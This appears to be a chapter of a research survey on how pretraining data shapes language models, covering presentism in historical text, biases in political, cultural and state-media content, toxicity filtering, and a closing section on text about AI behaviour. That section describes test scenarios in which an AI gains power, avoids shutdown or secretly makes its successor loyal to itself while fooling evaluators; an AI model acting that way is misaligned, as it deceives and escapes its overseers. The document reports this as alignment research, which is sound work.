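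| Training text | Score for 2010–2018 | Score for 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| No dates | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| A separate model for each year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Year prefix | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The gains from the prefix are small, and they shrank when the articles covered 2004 to 2018. The undated model did worse than the separate yearly models on facts that lasted less than five years and better on longer-lasting ones, as the averaging explanation predicts. With the prefix, the researchers could also update the model with newer articles in a thirtieth of the training steps that retraining took, without losing the older facts.

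These were news articles with a publication date in the web address or the page itself. Many other web pages have no such date. Using the crawl date instead would label some text from 2012 as being from 2020, which could teach a model to give outdated facts for 2020.

### Recent decades in quiz questions

*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) tested 30 open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on 8,640 French quiz questions. The models did best on questions about history and questions not tied to any period, and worse on questions about recent periods, especially the 2000s to the 2020s. The gap was smaller for several of the larger models but did not disappear.

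Mosolova and Seddah suggest that encyclopedias and teaching materials repeat older facts many times, while recent questions often concern news and entertainment, which corpora cover less consistently. This fits the idea that text about a year accumulates over time, but the quiz results don't separate the effect of a fact's age from that of its subject, because the recent questions include a lot of popular culture and the models also did poorly on questions about music, films and celebrities overall. Another language model assigned the questions to periods, so some labels are probably wrong. Thin coverage of the last year or two before a cutoff also can't explain poor results for the early 2000s, since writers have had two decades to cover those years.

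History quizzes mostly test names and dates that modern sources repeat, so a model can score well on them without describing the past accurately.

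## Why do models misrepresent earlier periods?

Presentism means reading or describing the past through present-day knowledge, language and norms. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows how subtle it can be by comparing two explanations of blood flow. A medical textbook from 1888 gives the stroke of the heart's ventricles as the "real cause", while a present-day language model calls the heart's contraction and relaxation the "primary driver". Both answers are right, but "primary driver" was a rare phrase before 1960, and it leaves room for other causes, which the textbook's wording does not.

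### Two opposite skews

Web corpora consist mostly of text from recent decades and contain very little from old books. None of the six sources in Olmo 3's pretraining mix is a library of old books. Adding every public-domain book that Google scanned at Harvard would have contributed only 242 billion tokens, about a twentieth as many as the web pages supplied.

Openly licensed collections have the opposite skew because of United States copyright. Copyright on older American books lasts at most 95 years, so each January another year's books become free to use. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes an openly licensed corpus, explains that books from 1928 became free in January 2024. Books from 1930 followed in January 2026. Because publishers produced more books over time, the supply of free text grows with publication year until 1930 and then drops sharply.

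Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Books 1.0*, give period shares for the Harvard scans, a collection of 1,075,899 volumes:

| Period | Share of all volumes | Share of volumes with a usable date |
|---|---|---|
| 1820–1920 | 60.6% | 89.2% |
| 1880–1910 | 36.6% | 54.0% |
| No usable date | 32.2% | – |

The undated volumes include all the periodicals, because the catalogue often gives the years a periodical ran rather than the year of the volume.

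*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) describes an open collection of about two trillion tokens that combines old and new text. It includes recent code, scientific papers and government documents, but its books and periodicals are at least 80 years old, and many date from the 18th and 19th centuries. The collection has little in common with a web corpus, since it contains less than 2% of the pages from the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb. Books and newspapers from the decades between 1931 and the start of the web are probably scarce in both web corpora and open collections like this one, because they are too recent to be out of copyright and were published before the web existed.

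### Whose writing survives

An old text can reach a corpus only if someone published it, a library kept it and someone scanned it. In *What Library Digitization Leaves Out*, Riddell and Bassett (2020) measured the combined effect of the last two steps. They took all 94 novels first published in the British Isles in 1838 and a random sample of 32 from 1836, then searched four large digital libraries for a scan of each first edition.

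They found scans of 84% of the novels. Among novels in several volumes, they found 95% of men's and 91% of women's. Among single-volume novels, which had less prestige, they found 85% of men's and 68% of women's. These gaps lowered women's share from 44% of the novels whose author's gender is known to 40% of those with a scan. The sample is small, so the difference between men's and women's single-volume novels could be partly due to chance.

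It is also unclear where the losses occurred. Scanning teams usually worked through whole shelves instead of choosing books, which suggests that the libraries' earlier collecting mattered more than the scanning did. But two of the libraries, at Oxford and in London, were legally entitled to a copy of every new British book.

The first step, getting published, probably excludes far more people than the other two steps. Most people alive in 1850 never published anything, and Underwood and colleagues acknowledge that a test based on published writing mainly reflects the experience of elites. Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, add that archives and libraries hold too much Western material compared with material from the rest of the world.

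Access rules can also limit what a corpus includes. *Wieszcz-XIX*, the Polish corpus of texts from 1800 to 1918, lacks the best collection of newspapers from the period because its developer could not download text from the Polish National Library's digital collection in the summer of 2026. The library has since opened access.

### Prompting and fine-tuning a modern model

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) tested the easiest way to get period prose from a modern model, which is to ask for it. The researchers gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the year of publication and asked it to continue in the same style. A classifier that estimated each continuation's date placed most of GPT-4o's text in the 21st century.

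They compared the estimated dates with those for real passages using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.310 when GPT-4o received one example and 0.350 when it received 20, so more examples didn't help. It was 0.006 for GPT-1914, a small model they had trained only on books from 1880 to 1914.

This seems to conflict with the mixture formula, under which a paragraph from 1913 should give old books more weight. Post-training may be the reason, since it taught GPT-4o a modern explanatory style. But pretraining probably contributes too. In the Polish experiments, when two modern base models continued a period text, they only partly kept its old spelling, while the models trained on period text preserved it.

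Fine-tuning worked better. After training on about 2,000 passages from the period, GPT-4o-mini produced text whose estimated dates almost matched the real ones (a divergence of 0.002). But the classifier only estimates dates, so it can miss an anachronistic idea written in a convincing style. The researchers therefore chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently before the First World War. One describes beriberi, now known to be a vitamin deficiency, as a fungal disease, and another describes a colourful sunrise on the Moon.

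Expert readers then saw four answers to each question and had to pick the real one:

| Source of the answer | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Book from 1905–1914 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on the period | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% |

Readers preferred the real passage to the fine-tuned model's by almost two to one, so they could still tell the difference, though not reliably. Some of the other answers contained remarks that showed they were not authentic, such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that".

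### Chronologic and the matched twins

Chronologic is a larger test of the same ability, with 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. Underwood and colleagues began with random volumes from the Harvard scans and rejected those by well-known authors, which modern models might have memorised. They then added books from perspectives that the scans underrepresent, including more books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English books published in Bombay, Peking and Tokyo.

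Each question specifies a context because people in the past disagreed. One asks how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu would have answered in 1922. Basu credited Indians with taking the lead. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 British colonial report that credits Macaulay. A model that gave a generic "old" view would fail this question.

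For models with public parameters, the researchers compared the probability of the real answer with the probabilities of three to seven wrong ones. They counted a question as correct if the real answer was the most probable. The test included talkie, trained on text from before 1931, and its matched twin, trained on FineWeb:

| Model | Fill-in questions | Constrained generation | Knowledge and inference |
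|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| talkie's web-trained twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6% | 9.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained further on period books | 36.2% | 14.9% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8% | 8.8% | 38.0% |

Each fill-in question is a period text with a phrase or sentence removed. In constrained generation, the task is to write a short passage that fits a given writer or publication, but in this version of the test the models only rank existing answers.

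The gap between the twins comes from their training text, and on fill-in questions much of it seems to be stylistic. The original Qwen models scored below chance (roughly 12% to 25%) on these questions because they assigned higher probability to modern-sounding wrong answers than to the authentic ones. Training the smaller Qwen model on only 119 period books raised its fill-in score almost to talkie's level. The same training added just five points on constrained generation and slightly lowered the score for knowledge and inference, so brief training on old prose is not enough to match talkie on those questions.

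Part of that lead could come from overlap with the test, because talkie's developers drew on the Harvard scans and its corpus may well contain some of the 187 books. The researchers checked four modern models for memorisation but not talkie. They kept the test books out of Qwen's extra training, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the gain on fill-in questions, though it is harder to rule out for the others.

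### Why commercial models write better answers

The ranking reverses when models write their own answers:

| Model | Fill-in questions | Constrained generation | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base model | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 |
| talkie, assistant | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

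The scores run from 0 to 100, and genuine period answers average 90 on constrained generation. A Claude model judged the answers by comparing them with real and false ones. On a sample of difficult pairs, its ranking matched human readers' rankings 69% of the time, about as often as the readers agreed with each other.

Talkie's base model gave the real answer the highest probability on 39.5% of the fill-in questions but wrote an acceptable answer for only 1.5%. This suggests that it mainly has trouble following the instructions, rather than lacking knowledge of the period. Commercial models are far better at following complicated instructions and also have access to what later writers have said about the period.

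The two scores also measure different things. To do well at ranking, a model must assign probabilities that resemble those of period writing across many possible answers. To do well at writing, it needs only one good answer, and a reasoning model can draft several and reject the bad ones. When the researchers showed reasoning models their own failed answers next to real ones, the models picked the real one 71% to 84% of the time. So a model can have modern habits and still suppress them well enough to write a convincing paragraph. A historian who wants to know how probable a statement was in 1870 would need a model that does well at ranking.

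These results also suggest that the 2025 finding about prompting is out of date. GPT-4o's answers in Chronologic sounded 79 years too modern on average, while GPT-6 Astra's were off by only four years. Prompts now help with substance too. GPT-5.4's scores fell by 6 to 14 points when questions were paired with the wrong historical contexts.

Some of the remaining error is caricature. Models put too many *thees* and *thous* in dialogue for 19th-century novels and make female characters unusually pious. Hindsight is another problem, at least in older models. Asked how an American army engineer in 1861 would have compared smooth-bore guns with the newer rifled ones, GPT-4o recommended using both "until rifled technology matures further", and its answer scored only 0.16 out of 1. Rifled guns did eventually prevail, but an engineer in 1861 couldn't have known that.

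### Five centuries of weather records

Presentism could also affect how models read old sources. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) tested this on descriptions of the weather in chronicles, newspapers and official records, most of them German. Climate historians had already rated each month from −3 (very cold) to +3 (very warm) relative to a local historical baseline. The researchers asked six models to rate 702 quotations from 1500 to 2000 on the same scale, then subtracted the experts' rating from the model's, so a positive error means the model's rating was too warm.

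| Date of source | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1599 | −0.33 | −0.53 | −0.68 |
| 1600–1699 | −0.28 | −0.78 | −0.70 |
| 1700–1799 | −0.27 | −0.33 | −0.48 |
| 1800–1849 | +0.46 | +0.30 | −0.02 |
| 1850–1899 | +0.60 | +0.50 | −0.01 |
| 1900–1949 | +1.01 | +0.59 | +0.20 |
| 1950–2000 | +0.81 | +0.21 | −0.52 |

In all six models, the errors were warmer for later sources, by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century. The source's year explained only 1% to 5% of the variance in each model's errors, so most of it had other causes. The trend still matters when comparing centuries, because Gemini's slope adds up to 1.7 points on a seven-point scale over 500 years.

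Creanga and Dinu attribute the trend to a present-day prior, a built-in expectation, based on today's world, that overrides the source. Their main evidence is a second test, in which they removed four-digit years and phrases such as "Anno Domini" from the quotations. The slopes of the four models they retested hardly changed.

The models therefore don't need explicit dates to produce the trend, but they may still take the period into account. Old German spelling, such as "schney" for "Schnee" (snow), still indicates a quotation's age. A prior that ignored age would tend to make the errors about equally warm in every century, but the errors for the three oldest centuries are cold in all six models.

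Another explanation fits those centuries better. The models may associate old text with cold weather. Much of the period before 1850 was colder than today, but the ratings compare each month with a local baseline, so this shouldn't affect them. If it does, that would still be presentism of a sort, since the model would be applying later knowledge to its source. Neither explanation accounts for the last row of the table, where the errors become cooler in the warmest decades.

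The trend may also have more ordinary explanations. The researchers balanced cold, neutral and warm months before 1900 but not after, which may exaggerate the warm errors in the 20th century. This imbalance can't explain the whole trend, because the errors had already become warmer by 1800–1849. Words such as "severe" may have changed meaning, and nobody has checked whether human readers make the same errors. Attaching false dates to the quotations, or modernising their spelling, would help separate these possibilities.

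Johansen and colleagues found related difficulties with English text. They asked GPT-5.5 to label emotions in 200 paragraphs from 17th-century books and compared the results with their own labels. Accuracy averaged 94% across six emotions, but that figure overstates the model's performance if most paragraphs lack any given emotion. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels, was 0.69 out of 1, and only 0.60 for irony. The researchers concede that they can't prove their own labels are better.

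### How later facts get into period-only models

The most direct way to keep later knowledge out of a model is to train it only on old text. These are three of the larger attempts:

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B (a family of models) | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several, from 1913 to 1946 |

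In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913. They deleted library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions from the scans. They also built a new tokenizer from this text, because an existing one would have brought in modern vocabulary. Because so little text was available, they trained the model on it about two and a half times over.

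Dates in library catalogues are a major source of leaks. For a journal, the catalogue may give the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can pass as one from before 1914. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaked answers to such volumes, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the other about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. An old book can also have a later introduction or footnotes. For some translations in the Polish corpus, the catalogue gave the date of the original work, which let in volumes of Proust in a Polish version from the late 1930s.

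Searching for modern words and dates catches some anachronistic texts but wrongly flags others. "Stalin" already appeared as a surname in the Polish press in 1914, and a newspaper from 1908 mentions a loan that runs until 1968. Scanning software had also misread the year 1289 in an encyclopedia as 1989. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to find anachronistic documents for the model talkie, but an early version of talkie could still name Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws.

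Modern influence can also enter during post-training, because no chatbot dialogues exist from 1913 or 1930. Talkie's developers made their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides. They then used one Claude model to judge talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. After training with an AI judge, a smaller version of talkie began to answer in numbered lists like those on modern websites. Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule: apart from a short list of function words, every word in a training answer had to come from the historical passage behind it. However, a modern model still wrote the first 1,000 or so questions.

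Luo and colleagues also measured leaks by asking several period-only models, though not Ranke-4B, about 1,744 historical events. They counted an answer as correct if it contained any correct information about the event. The assistant version of talkie answered correctly for 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. The best figures for TypewriterLM were about 20% before the cutoff, with 0.3% to 0.6% after it. The rates after the cutoff are low partly because the models forget or never learn many events. A model that can't recall most events from its own period won't recall many leaked ones either. The test also can't detect modern attitudes that leaked in without a date or a name.

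### Do period-only models remove the skew?

Training only on period text removes most of the skew towards the present. Luo and colleagues had a modern model rewrite everyday scenes from a common-sense test in older prose, so that baking cookies became baking biscuits at the hearth. On the rewritten questions, accuracy fell from 66.2% to 54.0% for Qwen3-4B, a modern model, and rose from 36.2% to 40.0% for TypewriterLM, a period-only model. There were fewer rewritten questions than originals, so the comparison isn't exact.

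These models have the skews of library collections instead. Harvard's scans supply 97.7% of TypewriterLM's text, which comes mostly from the United States and Britain. One library's purchases and one scanning project therefore determine most of what the model can learn about the world before 1914. The scans represent what people published in English in that period much better than a web corpus does, but they still leave out most of the people who were alive then.

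A cutoff date keeps later text out of the training data, but it doesn't teach a model to distinguish the 1840s from the 1920s. The remaining text is also unevenly spread over time, though on a smaller scale. Most of TypewriterLM's text dates from the 19th century, so its account of 1750 probably relies heavily on Victorian writers looking back. In Chronologic, Talkie's assistant version also sounded about 13 years too modern on average. Underwood and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of books from the end of the period.

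Such a model can still change how people today see the past. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral judgements. Those who talked to talkie became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral than people today. The researchers caution that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people in 1930 believed.

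## Do prejudice, toxicity and opinions in the corpus come out in the answers?

People on the web argue about politics, repeat stereotypes, insult each other and speculate about what AI will do, and a model trained on their text learns to continue all of it. But when a finished model gives a left-leaning or insulting answer, the cause may be post-training rather than the corpus. Some studies only compare a corpus with a model's answers, while others change the training text and measure the effect.

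### Left-leaning and right-leaning documents

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the political content of open training sets with the political positions of the models trained on them. They took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six training sets, leaving out code and mathematics. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, a category that includes everything without political content.

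| Training set | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example dialogues | Post-training Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
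| Preferred and rejected answers | Post-training Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The post-training sets contain less political text than the corpora, but that text is more skewed. These ratios measure skew against an equal split between left and right, and the researchers don't argue that a corpus should have one.

The percentages are rough. The classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones in a set of American news articles that people had already labelled, so it may undercount left-leaning text. Mistakes on neutral documents could matter more, because there are so many neutral documents. If the classifier mislabelled 1% of those in Dolma 3, those mistakes would make up about a sixth of everything it called political. However, the researchers also counted the articles in three of the corpora that came from news sites with known political leanings,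 and again found more left-leaning than right-leaning text.

To find the models' positions, they used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, on subjects such as free childcare. Each model responded to every statement 2,160 times, in different wordings and with different instructions. The statements covered eight policies, including stricter migration rules and more environmental protection. Another language model labelled which documents supported or opposed each policy, which gave every training set a score:

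stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

S is the number of supporting documents and O is the number of opposing ones, so 300 in favour and 100 against would give a score of 0.5. Each policy also had a score from −1 to 1 based on the models' answers. Across seven pairings of a model with its training set, the correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.88. The lowest correlation, 0.66 for Pythia, was not statistically significant.

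Each of these correlations uses only eight points, one per policy. A bigger problem is that the four pretraining corpora have nearly the same stances, with an average correlation of 0.96. A model's positions would therefore probably match another model's corpus about as well as its own, so the study can't show that a different corpus would have led to different positions. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as a correlation, not a cause. Their results do suggest that post-training isn't the whole explanation, because Olmo 3's base model leaned the same way as the post-trained versions on the eight policies, though more weakly.

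Comparing models from different companies tells us even less about the corpus. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* reports that models rate political figures differently depending on the developer's region and the language of the prompt. But a developer's region affects its training data, its moderation rules and the languages it supports, and outsiders can't separate their effects.

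### Food, clothing and names

Researchers have also studied cultural bias by comparing a model's answers with counts from its corpus. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) examined what OLMo-7B wrote about food and clothing in 110 cultures. When the corpus mentioned a culture often, more of the answers contained items that the model had apparently memorised for that culture. For some rarely mentioned cultures, none of the answers did. The model also tended to name extremely common items whatever culture the prompt specified.

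The mixture formula would predict this. If the corpus has hardly any text about a culture, the model can still mention the foods and clothes that are most common overall, even when the prompt names that culture. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers didn't retrain the model with more text about the neglected cultures.

More mentions don't always help. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, built a test with 58,086 names and other items associated with Arab or Western culture, in both Arabic and English. The gap in performance between the two cultures was smaller in English than in Arabic. In Arabic, models had trouble with some items that were very frequent in the pretraining data, because the same string can have several meanings. The name Karim, for example, is also the Arabic word for "generous". Models also had trouble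 with items that look like words in other languages written in Arabic script.

Naous and Xu trace part of this problem to the tokenizer, which gives frequent strings their own tokens. If a name and an ordinary word are the same string, the model has to infer from context which one the token stands for. The problem got worse with larger Arabic vocabularies, so adding Arabic text and tokens may not be enough to fix it.

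The choice of Arabic text matters too. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) describes an earlier version of the test, in which 16 models, some trained only on Arabic, often favoured Western items even when the prompt made an Arab setting clear. Of the Arabic corpora the earlier study examined, Wikipedia was the most skewed towards Western culture, although developers usually treat it as one of their best sources.

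### Further training on partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further trained two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, using a separate copy of each model for each of six text collections. Reddit and news sites each supplied one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one centrist collection. The researchers had removed probable hate speech from all six.

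The researchers then gave the models the political compass test, which has 62 statements and scores economic and social views from −10 to 10. The models generally shifted towards the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest reported shift was in RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97 (fairly conservative) to −3.03 (fairly liberal) after training on left-leaning subreddits. Most shifts were much smaller, and neither more text nor more passes through it pushed RoBERTa to the extremes. Text from after Donald Trump took office in January 2017 usually moved the models further from the centre than earlier text did.

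Because every copy started from the same model, the results are good evidence that the added text caused the differences, and direct evidence that the political leaning of a group of subreddits can affect a model. The size of the effect is harder to judge, since the political compass test has a vague scoring method and focuses on Western debates. The partisan text also came at the end of training, when text tends to have more influence.

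Feng and colleagues also trained four of the partisan RoBERTa models to detect hate speech, using identical examples. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but it varied with the target of the hate speech:

| Text used for further training | Black people | White people | Men | Christians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 86.2 | 85.6 | 87.8 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 85.1 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
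| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 89.6 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 86.9 | 83.7 | 87.7 |

The researchers conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate speech against minorities and right-leaning models are better when the target is a dominant group. The scores for detecting hate speech against Black and white people fit this conclusion, though the differences are under two points. The model trained on right-leaning Reddit did worst at detecting hate speech against men, which doesn't fit well.

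### Chinese state media

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, counted state-controlled text in a training corpus and also ran a better-controlled experiment. They took about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the government had scripted or selected, and searched for long overlaps in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl. They found matches in 3.1 million documents (1.64%), about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the share with matches ranged from 3% to 24%.

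Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. Removing those sites from a corpus would therefore leave most of this text in place, much as removing wikipedia.org left copies of its articles on other sites.

The researchers then trained Llama 2 13B further on three sets of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and a random sample of other CulturaX pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had the same effect, but it was smaller. Since the unscripted news covered the same topics and dates, the subject matter alone can't explain the extra effect of the scripted articles.

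When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original Llama 2 and the version fully trained on random web pages both answered that it is. The version fully trained on scripted news answered that it is not and called China a democratic country. Llama 2 had seen little Chinese text before this training, so the same articles would probably have less effect on a model already trained on a lot of Chinese text.

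The evidence about commercial models is weaker. Given the first half of distinctive 20-word phrases from the state-coordinated articles, models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed 3% to almost 10% of them, so they had very probably trained on some of this text. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, after translation into one language. They judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to the government in 75.3% of pairs about China and in about half of the pairs on other subjects. State media could explain this, but so could a more favourable tone in ordinary Chinese writing.

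In those of 37 other countries where the press was less free, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. Each of the 37 is home to most speakers of its main language. This is again a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the rest in many other ways. These audits used GPT-4o and older models, but Waight and colleagues report replicating the results with the newest models available at publication.

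Languages with little text on the web may be the most exposed to state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state media articles, estimates that state media makes up 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, the highest share it reports.

### Removing toxic text

With toxicity, researchers have been able to change the corpus from the start of pretraining. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. In one set of experiments, they removed a different source from The Pile each time and measured how much toxic text the model wrote and how well it recognised toxic text after fine-tuning for that task. The table gives the change from a model trained on everything:

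| Source removed | Share of corpus | Toxic output | Recognition of toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 6.9% | −6.2% | −1.3% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 6.9% | −5.2% | −1.5% |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −2.1% | −1.9% |
| Social media | 1.2% | +0.4% | +0.1% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | +4.2% | −0.4% |

Books had the most profanity and sexual content of any source, so it makes sense that removing them reduced toxic output. This also fits the earlier finding that GPT-1, trained on books, was more toxic than GPT-2. But the researchers removed nearly six times as much text when they took out books as when they took out social media, so the comparison doesn't show that social media is harmless.

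The exact figures are uncertain too, because Longpre and colleagues trained only one model for each version of the corpus. Removing code or legal, medical or academic text changed toxic output by up to 1.2% in either direction, so changes of that size may well be chance. The figure for books averages three tests, and most of the drop comes from one test, in which the score fell from 4.6 to 4.0 with a margin of error of about 0.7. Most of the evidence on Reddit-linked pages comes from RealToxicityPrompts, whose prompts come from the same kind of pages, so removing those pages may have affected that test more than it would affect other prompts.

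In another experiment, the researchers filtered C4 by toxicity score. Models trained on more heavily filtered text wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising it, which matters if a company wants to use them for moderation. The strictest filter removed 39% of the corpus and lowered performance on question-answering tests by 2.7% on average. Some of that loss probably came from training on less text. But when the researchers instead removed the least toxic 8% of the corpus, question answering improved by 1.7%, and the resulting model was the best at recognising toxicity.

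Longpre and colleagues found that removing low-quality text from the training data increased toxic output and, surprisingly, so did removing high-quality text. They recommend that during pretraining developers preserve a model's ability to recognise toxicity, and that they control its output later.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic text makes a model easier to correct. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%, and they trained two models at each level.

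They then tried several ways to reduce toxic output. One was a prompt asking for respectful answers. Another was steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxic text while it writes. They also used preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The table compares models trained with no 4chan text and with 10%, on two tests where higher scores mean more toxic output:

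| Correction | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Without any correction, the 4chan text made the model more toxic, as expected from the training objective. But under every correction in the table, the model trained on 4chan text was less toxic than the model trained without it. Steering helped most when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and helped less at higher shares.

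Li and colleagues explain this by how a model represents concepts. A model can represent a concept as a direction v in its internal space, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. They measure the overlap of concept i with its closest neighbour:

entanglement = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j

Each v has length 1, so the result is 0 when the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 when it coincides with another. In a toy model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, a pattern overlapped less with the others as it became more common in the training data. If a language model was trained on little toxic text, its direction for toxicity may overlap with those of harmless concepts, so steering away from toxicity also disrupts those concepts. Results from language models give this account modest support. Simple classifiers that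 used the models' internal activity recognised toxic text about one point better after the models were trained with 25% 4chan text.

Strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the model trained on 4chan, so it is fairer to compare them at steering strengths that result in similar loss. Medium steering raised the 4chan model's loss to 2.85, and strong steering raised the clean model's to 2.88. At these strengths, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). With weaker steering, the 4chan model had a clearer advantage.

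The paper also reports that toxic training text made a steered model harder to attack with prompts designed to produce harmful answers. The attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 46% for the steered clean model. With only 200 prompts, that difference could easily be chance.

The experiment weakens the case for removing all toxic text from a corpus, at least if the developer plans to correct the model afterwards. It doesn't show that developers should add 4chan. The models with 4chan text had more training text overall, and the researchers didn't compare them with models given the same amount of polite forum discussion. Ordinary web corpora also contain some toxic text.

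### Text about how AI behaves

A corpus also contains stories, news and research about AI, much of it about systems that deceive people or resist control. When a prompt describes a model as an AI assistant, this text becomes more relevant to what comes next, so it could affect how the model behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models pretrained on about 550 billion tokens.

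The main corpus had the usual amount of text about AI. For a filtered version, the researchers used lists of terms to remove most documents about AI and about hostile non-human characters, and replaced them with other documents from the corpus. Two further versions added synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the training tokens. The AI systems in these documents behaved well in high-stakes situations in one version and badly in the other.

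Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 questions from articles, podcasts and textbooks on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers one aligned action, which respects human intentions and oversight, and one misaligned action, which might help an AI gain power or avoid being shut down. In one example, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' official goals, or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values while fooling the evaluators. The researchers varied the wording of the prompts and the order of the options.

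These are the base models' results:

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article and podcast questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45% to 9% alone would be weak evidence of a general change, because the researchers generated the added documents from those same questions. For each question, they generated an average of about 2,800 documents on well-behaved AI in similar situations. They generated none for the textbook questions, so the fall from 40% to 6% is better evidence that the effect generalises. However, the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and the aligned options may have a recognisable style.

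A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half of the time, so the ordinary model's 45% doesn't necessarily show a strong tendency to misbehave. It may often have favored neither option by much. The evidence that existing text about AI makes models worse is also weaker than the evidence that the added documents help. Removing that text helped, but the term lists flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, so the filtering was a large change to the corpus. Adding documents about badly behaved AI made only a small difference on the article and podcast questions and none on the textbook questions.

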